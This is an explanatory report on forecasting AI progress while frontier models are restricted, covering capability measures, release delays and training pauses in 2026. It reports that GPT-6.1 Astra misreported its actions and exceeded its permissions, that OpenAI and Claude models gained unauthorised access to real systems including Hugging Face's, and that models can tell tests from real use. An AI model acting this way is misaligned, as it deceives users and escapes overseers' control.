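# Forecasting AI progress when access is restricted: competing views and the signs that would tell them apart

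## How AI capability is measured, and what can keep a model from the public

AI forecasters try to estimate how capable AI systems will be at a future date, usually by plotting the test results of successive models against their release dates and extending the line. This method works as long as developers release their best models soon after building them, but since April 2026 they have often not done so. They have withheld several of the strongest models, offered others only to vetted users, delayed some at a government's request and kept some for their own work. If published results level off now, progress may have slowed, or it may have continued in models that outsiders could not test.

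The *existing frontier* is the most capable AI model that exists anywhere on a given date, released or not. The *public frontier* is the most capable model that the general public can use and test on that date. The *release lag* is the time between when a developer first has a capability and when the general public can use it.

In autumn 2026 there was a visible gap between the best public models and the best unreleased ones. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from those findings, whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes all three as better than any the public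 has seen (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI developing its own successors). If the July model was already better than any public model when its training ended, Anthropic had held capabilities unavailable to the public for more than three months by the time METR published.

### From pretraining to release

A general-purpose model starts with pretraining, in which its developer runs an enormous body of text, images or audio through a neural network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a base model. A *gate* is a condition that must be met before training, internal use or release can go ahead, such as a safety test, a security measure or a government's approval. A gate on pretraining prevents the capability from being developed at all. In OpenAI's *Perplexity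 and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist proposed such a gate, under which developers would agree on a level of capability and not go beyond it until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

Further training, called post-training, makes the base model useful. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples and reward good answers (reinforcement learning), then test and retrain it until they are satisfied with the results. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since January 2025 have increasingly come from this stage and from extra computation when the model is used. So a pause in post-training also limits the most capable existing models, even when the base model is complete.

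Next, the developer's own staff may use the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Such a model often has fewer safeguards than a released product and more access, and may read private code, change experimental code or start training runs. Users, journalists and independent researchers reveal a good deal about released products, but they can't observe a model that is only used internally. Developers can restrict internal use too. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi reviews the safety document that OpenAI published with those two models in November 2026 and notes that OpenAI put controls on its own use of them similar to those on outside use.

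Some developers then let outsiders test a model before release. For Claude Fable 5.2, also from November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists METR, the AI Security Institute (a British government body) and Frontier Design as outside testers. A developer or a government can make release depend on what the testers find. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous capability.

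A developer may then restrict who can use a model. OpenAI ran a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models before making them generally available on 9 July 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026). Anthropic uses *tiered access*, offering a model with fewer safeguards to vetted users and a more restricted version to everyone else. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but any paying subscriber can use Fable, while organisations have to apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical work. Publicly available capability can therefore lag further behind restricted capability in cybersecurity than in ordinary office work, even when the underlying model is the same.

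Price can still limit who uses a model after its general release. According to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, in September 2026 OpenAI included GPT-6 Astra in a subscription at $20 a month, while Anthropic reserved Fable 5.1 for plans starting at $100.

The stages overlap. Staff can work with an early version of a model while post-training continues, so a capability develops over a period, and any estimate of the release lag is uncertain by at least the length of that period.

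### What holds a model back

Governance constraints are rules and decisions, such as a law, a government's request, or a company's own safety policy. Anthropic's policy, as Rodriguez describes it, sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

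Economic constraints on release come from serving costs and scarce chips. In 2024 Anthropic announced a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, for later that year but did not release it. Large models are expensive to run: Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for the earlier Claude 3 Opus, compared with $15 for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* gives two accounts of what happened. Analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote that the model had performed well and that Anthropic had used it to improve Sonnet, which left little reason to sell the more expensive model. Bloomberg reported that the timetable was slipping, at a time when all the leading developers were getting disappointing results from large training runs. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model was held back because it cost too much to serve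 or because it performed worse than expected.

Security constraints address three threats: theft of the model, misuse by its users, and a model acting outside its permissions. The application procedure for Mythos, for example, is aimed at misuse. The same delay is often both a security and a governance constraint, because the trigger in a company's safety policy is usually a security threat. A decision would end a governance delay, cheaper serving or more chips would end an economic one, and a working safeguard would end a security one.

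Whether a constraint delays release or slows development depends mostly on the stage it affects. The cost of serving customers and the risk that customers misuse the model arise only once it has customers, so they delay release without directly slowing training, though knock-on effects such as lost revenue may slow it. Most legal duties work the same way, since they apply mainly when a company releases a system externally, as Kwon and Casper show, although laws in California and New York explicitly address internal use as well. Scarce chips can both delay release and slow development, because training and serving compete for the same hardware. A model that acts outside its permissions is dangerous inside the laboratory even before release, and its developer may have to stop a training run or withdraw the model from its own staff. The trained parameters can be stolen as soon as they exist,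 so protecting them can also hold up internal work. A company's safety policy slows development only if it sets conditions that must be met before training or internal use.

### Three measures of capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score per model. A single benchmark no longer separates the best models once they get nearly everything right. Epoch therefore uses results from models that took several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is relative to the others, and gives every model a score on one common scale. The scale is arbitrary. According to Globaia, which charts the index, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, only differences between scores are meaningful, and earlier scores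 can shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates the index. Each model needs at least four benchmark results, which Epoch takes from developers and third parties or produces itself. A model that no outsider can run has no ECI score unless its developer publishes results, though a developer can calculate its own version of the index, as Anthropic does.

The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI calculated that figure before the newest models appeared. Another Epoch AI analysis splits the series at April 2024 and finds a rise of about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after it. At 14 points a year, a three-month release lag would leave the best public model about 3.5 points behind the best unreleased one. That gap is barely larger than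 the uncertainty in a single score. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in Epoch's table when Anthropic released it in June 2026, and its 90% interval extends a little over 3 points either way. Models with high scores can also fall short on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

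The *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times people on a suite of tasks, most of them in software, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. The model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is a good deal shorter. Testers have to run the model as an agent with tools on long tasks, so they need either a public release or the developer's cooperation. The large AI companies give METR free computing credits but no money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*.

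The longest tasks in the suite limit what it can measure, so once a model solves some of the hardest, the results give little information about how much further it could go. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, uses Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as an example. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of the suite, where METR warned that measurements remain noisy.

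*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, evaluated public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes tasks METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and gives the doubling time in the original plot as about four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) credits the news site The Information with a newer doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of about one work week for recent models, including GPT-6 Astra. These newer figures are third-hand and deserve some caution. At doubling times of 3.6 to 4 months, the horizon grows eightfold to tenfold in a year. Three months of hidden progress would multiply it by about 1.7 or 1.8,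 which would be too small to detect within an interval like the one for Opus 4.6, whose ends differ by a factor of 13.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR's human times come from a very small, biased sample of its peers. If people took twice as long as they should have on every task, the horizons would all be wrong but the doubling time would not change. Errors that grow with task length would distort the trend as well, and the longest tasks matter most for the newest models. METR's own update supports the objection that the tasks are contrived. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful.

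*Log-perplexity*, also called cross-entropy loss, is a base model's average error in predicting the next token, or piece of text, in held-out data, which was kept out of its training. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaging over the text and reversing the sign. Lower is better. A model that always gave equal probability to ten tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10 and a log-perplexity of about 2.3, in natural logarithms. The measurement requires the base model and a suitable held-out text, so in practice the developer does it. It is available the earliest of the three measures because it needs no post-training or release. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI published its own series of log-perplexity measurements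 in November 2026, using a snapshot of company code.

Log-perplexity has major limitations as a measure of capability, and OpenAI names the main ones. Developers use different data, so their figures can't be compared directly. Nobody knows the lowest value a perfect predictor could reach. Letting a model reason before answering adds a great deal of capability without lowering perplexity at all. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, for example, sees little difference on OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

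### Four forecasts

Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Restricted access also makes it uncertain how much of that progress the public will see. Four forecasts each cover both the pace of progress and how much of it will be public.

On the *steady path*, capability continues its recent trend and restrictions change only who has access. The public frontier then trails the existing frontier by a fairly stable lag, and a stable lag doesn't change the slope of the published trend.

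*Selective exposure* is the forecast that developers' internal models will keep getting more capable while the public sees a shrinking or chosen part of that capability. The release lag would grow, or whole fields would disappear from public view, and published results would understate AI progress.

Under an *input slowdown*, limits on compute, money or power slow the existing frontier itself. This requires no decision by anyone to hold back.

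The *paced path* is the forecast that deliberate limits, whether agreed or imposed, will slow the existing frontier. These limits would have to cover training or internal use, because developers could keep advancing the existing frontier under a rule that covered only release.

More than one of these views can be right, for different periods or domains. Developers might restrict their best cybersecurity capabilities to themselves and a few vetted users for years, while models for office work reach the public after a consistent delay of a few months. An electricity shortage could slow every developer in 2027 and ease in 2028, just as an agreement to limit training takes effect.

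## Models held back, restricted or paused, 2019 to 2026

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose. OpenAI withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It published the smallest version immediately and two larger ones in May and August, while it and a few outside research groups looked for signs of misuse. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse and published the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

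Publishing GPT-2 meant putting its parameters online, and a developer cannot recall parameters once people have downloaded them. The developers that restricted models in 2026 instead sell access to models on servers they control. They can admit customers one at a time, add a filter after release or switch a model off overnight, and they did all three between April and November 2026.

Nine release restrictions from those months have a known or approximate date. The table counts the days from when each restriction began or was announced to when ordinary customers could use the model. If the model never became public, the count ends when the most closely related public model became available.

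| Start | Model | Who decided | Stated reason | Who kept access | Days until wider release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Feb 2019 | GPT-2, largest version | OpenAI | Fake news, spam, abuse | OpenAI and a few research groups | 264 |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Over 40 organisations, about 200 by June | 63, to Fable 5 |
| 12 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | National security; a reported way around safeguards | No customers at first; some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after 26 June | 19 |
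| 26 Jun 2026 | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Government security review | A small group of partners in the US | 13 |
| 7 Aug 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Possibly critical cyber capability | OpenAI, under stricter controls | 27, to the first customers |
| 28 Sep 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Misreported its actions and exceeded its permissions | No outside users announced | 50, to GPT-6.2 Astra |
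| 30 Sep 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Safety concerns, further testing | Vetted security partners, testers, government | 13 |
| Late Oct 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | None reported | Cyber defenders | About 14 |
| 5 Nov 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | Critical cyber capability | Selected security customers | No general release announced |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Fewer cyber and biology safeguards | Verified organisations | 0 for its public version, Fable 5.2 |

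### Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and the export controls

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in software. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, joined a shared effort called Project Glasswing, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous public model, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous capabilities, said Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands, and unlike earlier models it could also write the code to exploit them.

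It's debatable whether Anthropic delayed this model. Graham told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. It chose a restricted launch after feedback from internal testing and from an even smaller outside group. NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026) reports that the group of users then grew to about 200 organisations by June, including the US government. The 63 days in the table therefore measure how long the public waited for something comparable, rather than a delay against a schedule.

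The comparable model was Claude Fable 5, whose release Nolan (2026) reported on 9 June in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. At the same time, Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the safeguards that made the public version possible. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards. The safeguards relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look useful for a cyberattack. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some distance from anything dangerous.

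Fable 5 was public for three days. On the evening of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all customers. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the order. The department used export-control powers, which normally govern sales of sensitive technology abroad. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model.

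The government was reacting to a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specifics. Most of what outsiders know about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in playing it down. The company says that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 was reported to have found. It also argued that applying such a strict standard to everyone would halt all new releases by the leading developers. Anthropic says that testers from the Commerce Department's AI centre later agreed that its safeguards, old and new, were extraordinarily strong. The department's reasoning isn't public in comparable detail.

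Anthropic then trained another classifier, which by its account blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This change also made the model flag more harmless requests during routine coding. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Customers lost Fable 5 on 12 June and got it back on 1 July, 19 days later, which is a little longer than the two weeks given in the title of Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

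The clause about foreign employees may be the most interesting part of the order for a forecaster, because it restricted internal deployment as well as sales, at least for some of Anthropic's staff. None of the other eight restrictions is known to have involved a government limiting who could use a model inside the company that built it.

### Previews before general release

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities to share them voluntarily with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. GPT-5.6 was an early test of that arrangement. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" (cited in McNeal, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI said only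 that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that access was limited to the United States.

OpenAI complied, but in the same announcement it objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending against cyberattacks. The company expected the preview to last a couple of weeks, and it lasted 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July, well within the 30 days in the executive order.

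OpenAI voluntarily delayed its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it determined that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating dangerous capabilities. It paused parts of its work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April but had not announced a slowdown in its development.

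OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, 27 days after the warning, and said that paying ChatGPT subscribers would get it over the following days. The company hadn't published a planned release date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

On 30 September, Google also said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, AFP reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first users included cybersecurity partners in Fairwind, a Google programme that vets organisations and lets only approved teams within them use the model. Participants may not resell or share their access, and Google had set no date for a public release, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

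The wait lasted 13 days. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*. People using Gemini for free still couldn't use Argon, as Digital Trends notes in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Google then gave Gemini 4 Carbon, which it calls its most capable reasoning model, to cyber defenders in late October and to customers generally on 10 November. Those dates come from TecAdmin (2026), a roundup of the developers' own announcements, and the start of the preview for cyber defenders is uncertain by several days.

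### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI scrapped

OpenAI scrapped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex over safety concerns, Zeff reported on 28 September (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Zeff reported that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

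These faults help explain why OpenAI abandoned the release instead of limiting it to vetted customers. Vetting helps keep out customers who might misuse a model, but it does little about a model that misleads an honest customer or acts beyond the customer's instructions. Filtering dangerous requests doesn't help much either, since the request may be ordinary. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making later models safer, and it expected those models to be even more capable.

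GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after Zeff's report. The cancelled update had been planned for October, so the public waited between 17 and 47 extra days for an improved Astra. This is the only one of the nine cases with a reported launch target. Bloomberg (2026) counts nearly two months between the cancelled update and the new release.

OpenAI's response to a Critical rating also changed. In August it paused work on GPT-6 Astra because the model might receive that rating. TecAdmin reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical but released both to paying customers, with tighter safeguards that OpenAI says also restrict some legitimate security testing. Outsiders can therefore no longer predict from a dangerous-capability rating alone whether a model will be late.

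### Versions for vetted users only

Two of the November releases, including GPT-6 Cyber, have no announced date for release to the general public. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, and OpenAI offers it to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for security professionals. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that access will widen to all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks. The model scored 48.5% on OpenAI's own test of exploiting known flaws, compared with 32.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber. Independent verification of such results is limited so far.

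Mythos 5.2 is available to organisations that Anthropic has verified and to some corporate customers through a security product. Its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, appeared on the same day. In April Anthropic had withheld an entire model from the public, including its coding and research abilities, because of what it could do in cybersecurity. By November it could release the general abilities immediately and hold back only the dangerous ones. For office workers, the wait for a public version had fallen from 63 days to none. Anthropic has announced no date for giving unvetted security researchers the abilities it held back.

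### Pauses that reached training

Five pauses or delays in 2026 went further than release and affected the making of models. OpenAI and Anthropic account for all five.

| Period | Developer | What stopped | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident; signs of critical cyber capability in Astra | Two weeks, exact dates not given |
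| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | At least 10 days |
| Summer, announced 31 August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Claude models' unauthorised access to real systems | Several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days |
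| Undated, reported in November | Anthropic | Pretraining of a recent model, delayed | To strengthen security | Unknown |

The most detailed account of the summer pauses is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). In July, during a test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Later it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while staff secured the research environments and extended monitoring.

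OpenAI put its largest training run on hold but continued smaller runs and evaluations, as Fortune (2026) also reported. The smaller runs and evaluations were partly meant to check how its models behaved before it committed to the largest run. On 18 August, many training and testing jobs involving Astra were still waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems, with safety research first in the queue. OpenAI later said it restarted its largest run on 28 August. It is unclear when the hold began, so the ten days in the table, counted from the announcement, are a minimum.

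According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI insisted that the new measures were part of a general tightening of standards as its models improved, not only a reaction to the break-in. Some of the extra computing work will continue after any pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds computing work equal to roughly 20% of the model use it covers, though this varies a great deal from job to job.

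The September pause was shorter but broader. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that it began on 20 September and covered evaluation as well as training. OpenAI's staff also lost the use of its frontier models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal inference (running the models for its own work) resumed on 1 October.

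OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That was 22 days after training had resumed, and the pause itself had lasted only 11 days. Anyone relying on public statements in mid-October would have believed that OpenAI's frontier training had been stopped for almost a month. On 17 November, Bloomberg still wrote that OpenAI had "only recently" resumed. A forecaster who uses announced pause dates in a model of AI progress could easily overestimate the lost time by a factor of two or three.

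Anthropic has published less. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 31 August it said that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and had paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks for reward. It didn't say what share of its total training these environments made up, so the pause could have been much smaller than OpenAI's two-week pause, or larger.

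There is even less evidence for the delay to pretraining. The only source is a sentence in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which reports that Anthropic told Axios it had put off pretraining a recent model to strengthen security. The model, the date and the length of the delay are unknown. Delaying pretraining holds up every later stage, whereas a developer that pauses reinforcement learning still has a finished base model to return to.

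### How long, at what stage and in which fields

Seven of the nine release restrictions in 2026 had ended by 17 November, after a median of about 19 days. Five of them ended with the release of the restricted model, after 13 to 27 days, and the other two ended with the release of a different model, after 50 and 63 days. This suggests that a model tends to come out within a month if its developer still intends to sell it in its present form. However, this is based on only five cases, and Astra's 27 days are counted only until its first customers got access.

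Restrictions were short but frequent. At least one named model was unavailable to the general public on about 167 of the 224 days between 7 April and 17 November, or three days in four. This count excludes versions reserved for vetted users and treats GPT-6.1 Astra as withheld until GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it.

All these durations understate the release lag, because they start when the developer or the government made the restriction public. Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview internally before 7 April. The table omits the three unreleased models that METR examined in the autumn, one of which had finished training in July, because Anthropic never announced that it was restricting them. The average is also biased towards short restrictions, because it includes only those that have ended. It leaves out GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2, which have no end date. Mythos Preview counts as 63 days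 because Fable 5 took its place, although by 24 November Anthropic had kept some version of Mythos from the general public for 231 days.

Restrictions on release outnumber pauses in training nine to five, or nine to four if OpenAI's two overlapping summer measures count as one. Only GPT-6 Astra's delay clearly belongs to both groups. The decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra became public during OpenAI's September pause, but the two had different causes. The two OpenAI pauses with known dates or lengths total about 25 days, and smaller training runs continued during at least the summer one. No developer is known to have stopped a pretraining run partway through.

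Cybersecurity was involved in eight of the nine release restrictions, either as the stated reason or in the choice of who kept access. For Argon and Carbon, it mostly showed in who kept access, since Google said little publicly about particular dangers. Biology appears only in the rules for Mythos 5.2. Developers mostly restricted releases because of what customers might do with a model. The restriction on GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one that did not involve cybersecurity, and that model's faults more closely resemble the reasons for the training pauses, which were mostly things the models themselves had done.

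The US government was behind two of the nine restrictions, both in June and within 24 days of the executive order. The developers presented every later one as their own decision, so their staff are an important source on what may come next. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which reported on 24 November that some employees doubt whether certain unreleased models can ever be released safely. According to unwire.hk's summary of the same report, both companies were discussing whether to keep their most capable models in-house or to open them only for particular uses, such as business software or scientific research. Neither had made a formal decision. Either step would extend restrictions with no end date, which so far apply mainly to cybersecurity and biology, to general-purpose models.

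## The view that restrictions change access but not the pace

In 2026, developers restricted access to finished models more often than they stopped making new ones. The basic reason for expecting AI progress to continue at a steady pace is that a developer can still learn from a model it has restricted, and its competitors continue developing their own.

### Public scores stayed close to the trend

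GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in August 2025. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured, the best public score would have reached about 161.7 by 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that day, scored 162.5, even though Anthropic had by then kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months. Epoch fitted its rate partly to these same models, so the match is not an independent test of the trend, but it does show that the first big restriction of the year did not visibly slow the rise in the best public score.

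No model beat Fable 5's record in the next twelve weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both from July, scored about a point lower, and Epoch's data ended at the start of September, just before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Scores rise in steps, so a pause of three months is normal and need not mean a slowdown. The record also went unbroken for 96 days in late 2024 and for 104 days in early 2025, and Epoch still describes the whole period as a straight line.

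The trend is only about two years old. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looks for changes of pace in four measures, including the ECI, METR's time horizon and a composite of mathematics tests. It uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so that doubling at regular intervals appears as a straight line. According to Epoch AI, growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, some months after the ECI's change of pace, as developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Extending the older ECI trend of 8 points a year from April 2024 would have predicted a best score of about 145 for June 2026, more than 17 points too low. The steady path assumes that there will be no similar change of pace in either direction.

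### Competitors make delay expensive

A developer that withholds its best model can't stop other developers from releasing theirs. Since September 2024, a new model has taken Epoch's record about every 53 days. Google held the record twice in that time, for 16 and 23 days.

The leading developers' models are also close in capability. When Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5, the strongest public model, in June, the public frontier fell only slightly. The best model left on the market, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 0.8 points less, which is about three weeks of progress at the trend rate.

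Revenue adds to the pressure. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a year) tripled in a year to over $40 billion. Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. A month of progress at the trend rate is about 1.2 points, which corresponds to about 20% more revenue on their estimate. If that relationship held exactly, a company that stayed one month behind the trend would lose a sixth of its revenue, or more than $500 million a month at OpenAI's size. The real loss is probably smaller, because customers don't all leave as soon as a competitor is ahead. The three forecasters also point out that revenue depends on things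 their estimate leaves out, such as how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

The mostly short delays of 2026 fit this account reasonably well. Customers also had alternatives. In the weekly newsletter *AI #197*, Zvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but found it less useful than before in many ways, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. A week earlier, in *AI #196*, he had called the feedback on Google's new Gemini Neon remarkably positive.

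This pressure lasts only as long as some strong competitor keeps releasing models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for all the leading developers to slow down together, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If they all did, none would lose customers to the others, and the commercial argument for short delays would be much weaker.

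### What the US government has asked for

Neither President Trump's June executive order nor the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directed anyone to train more slowly. Trump also disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

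Some newer government measures strengthen the targets an attacker might choose rather than restrict the models. In early December, the White House's cyber office, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly issued a statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The government and eight technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Zvi reported both statements while the situation was still unclear. In November he also noted a new national policy on nucleic acid screening, which checks synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. If such defences work, a government has less reason to limit the models.

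But six months of light-handed policy is a short record. The government cut off access to Fable 5 only ten days after an executive order that asked for voluntary cooperation, and by late November US senators were calling for action on AI. The order against Fable 5 already limited who could use the model inside its developer, and a government willing to do that could also restrict training.

### What published timelines assume

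Forecasters often publish a date by which they expect AI to reach some milestone. An early date may support the view that restrictions don't change the pace of progress, but only if the forecaster considered pauses and regulation. It can easily be unclear whether they did, as with the regular forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a research group.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder", the date by which he thinks one is as likely as not to have arrived, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as an Automated Coder when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, he and his colleagues admitted that they had not made clear whether such dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Their supporting documents implied that the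 dates did, but the group had hardly thought about it, and some members had explicitly assumed there would be no slowdown.

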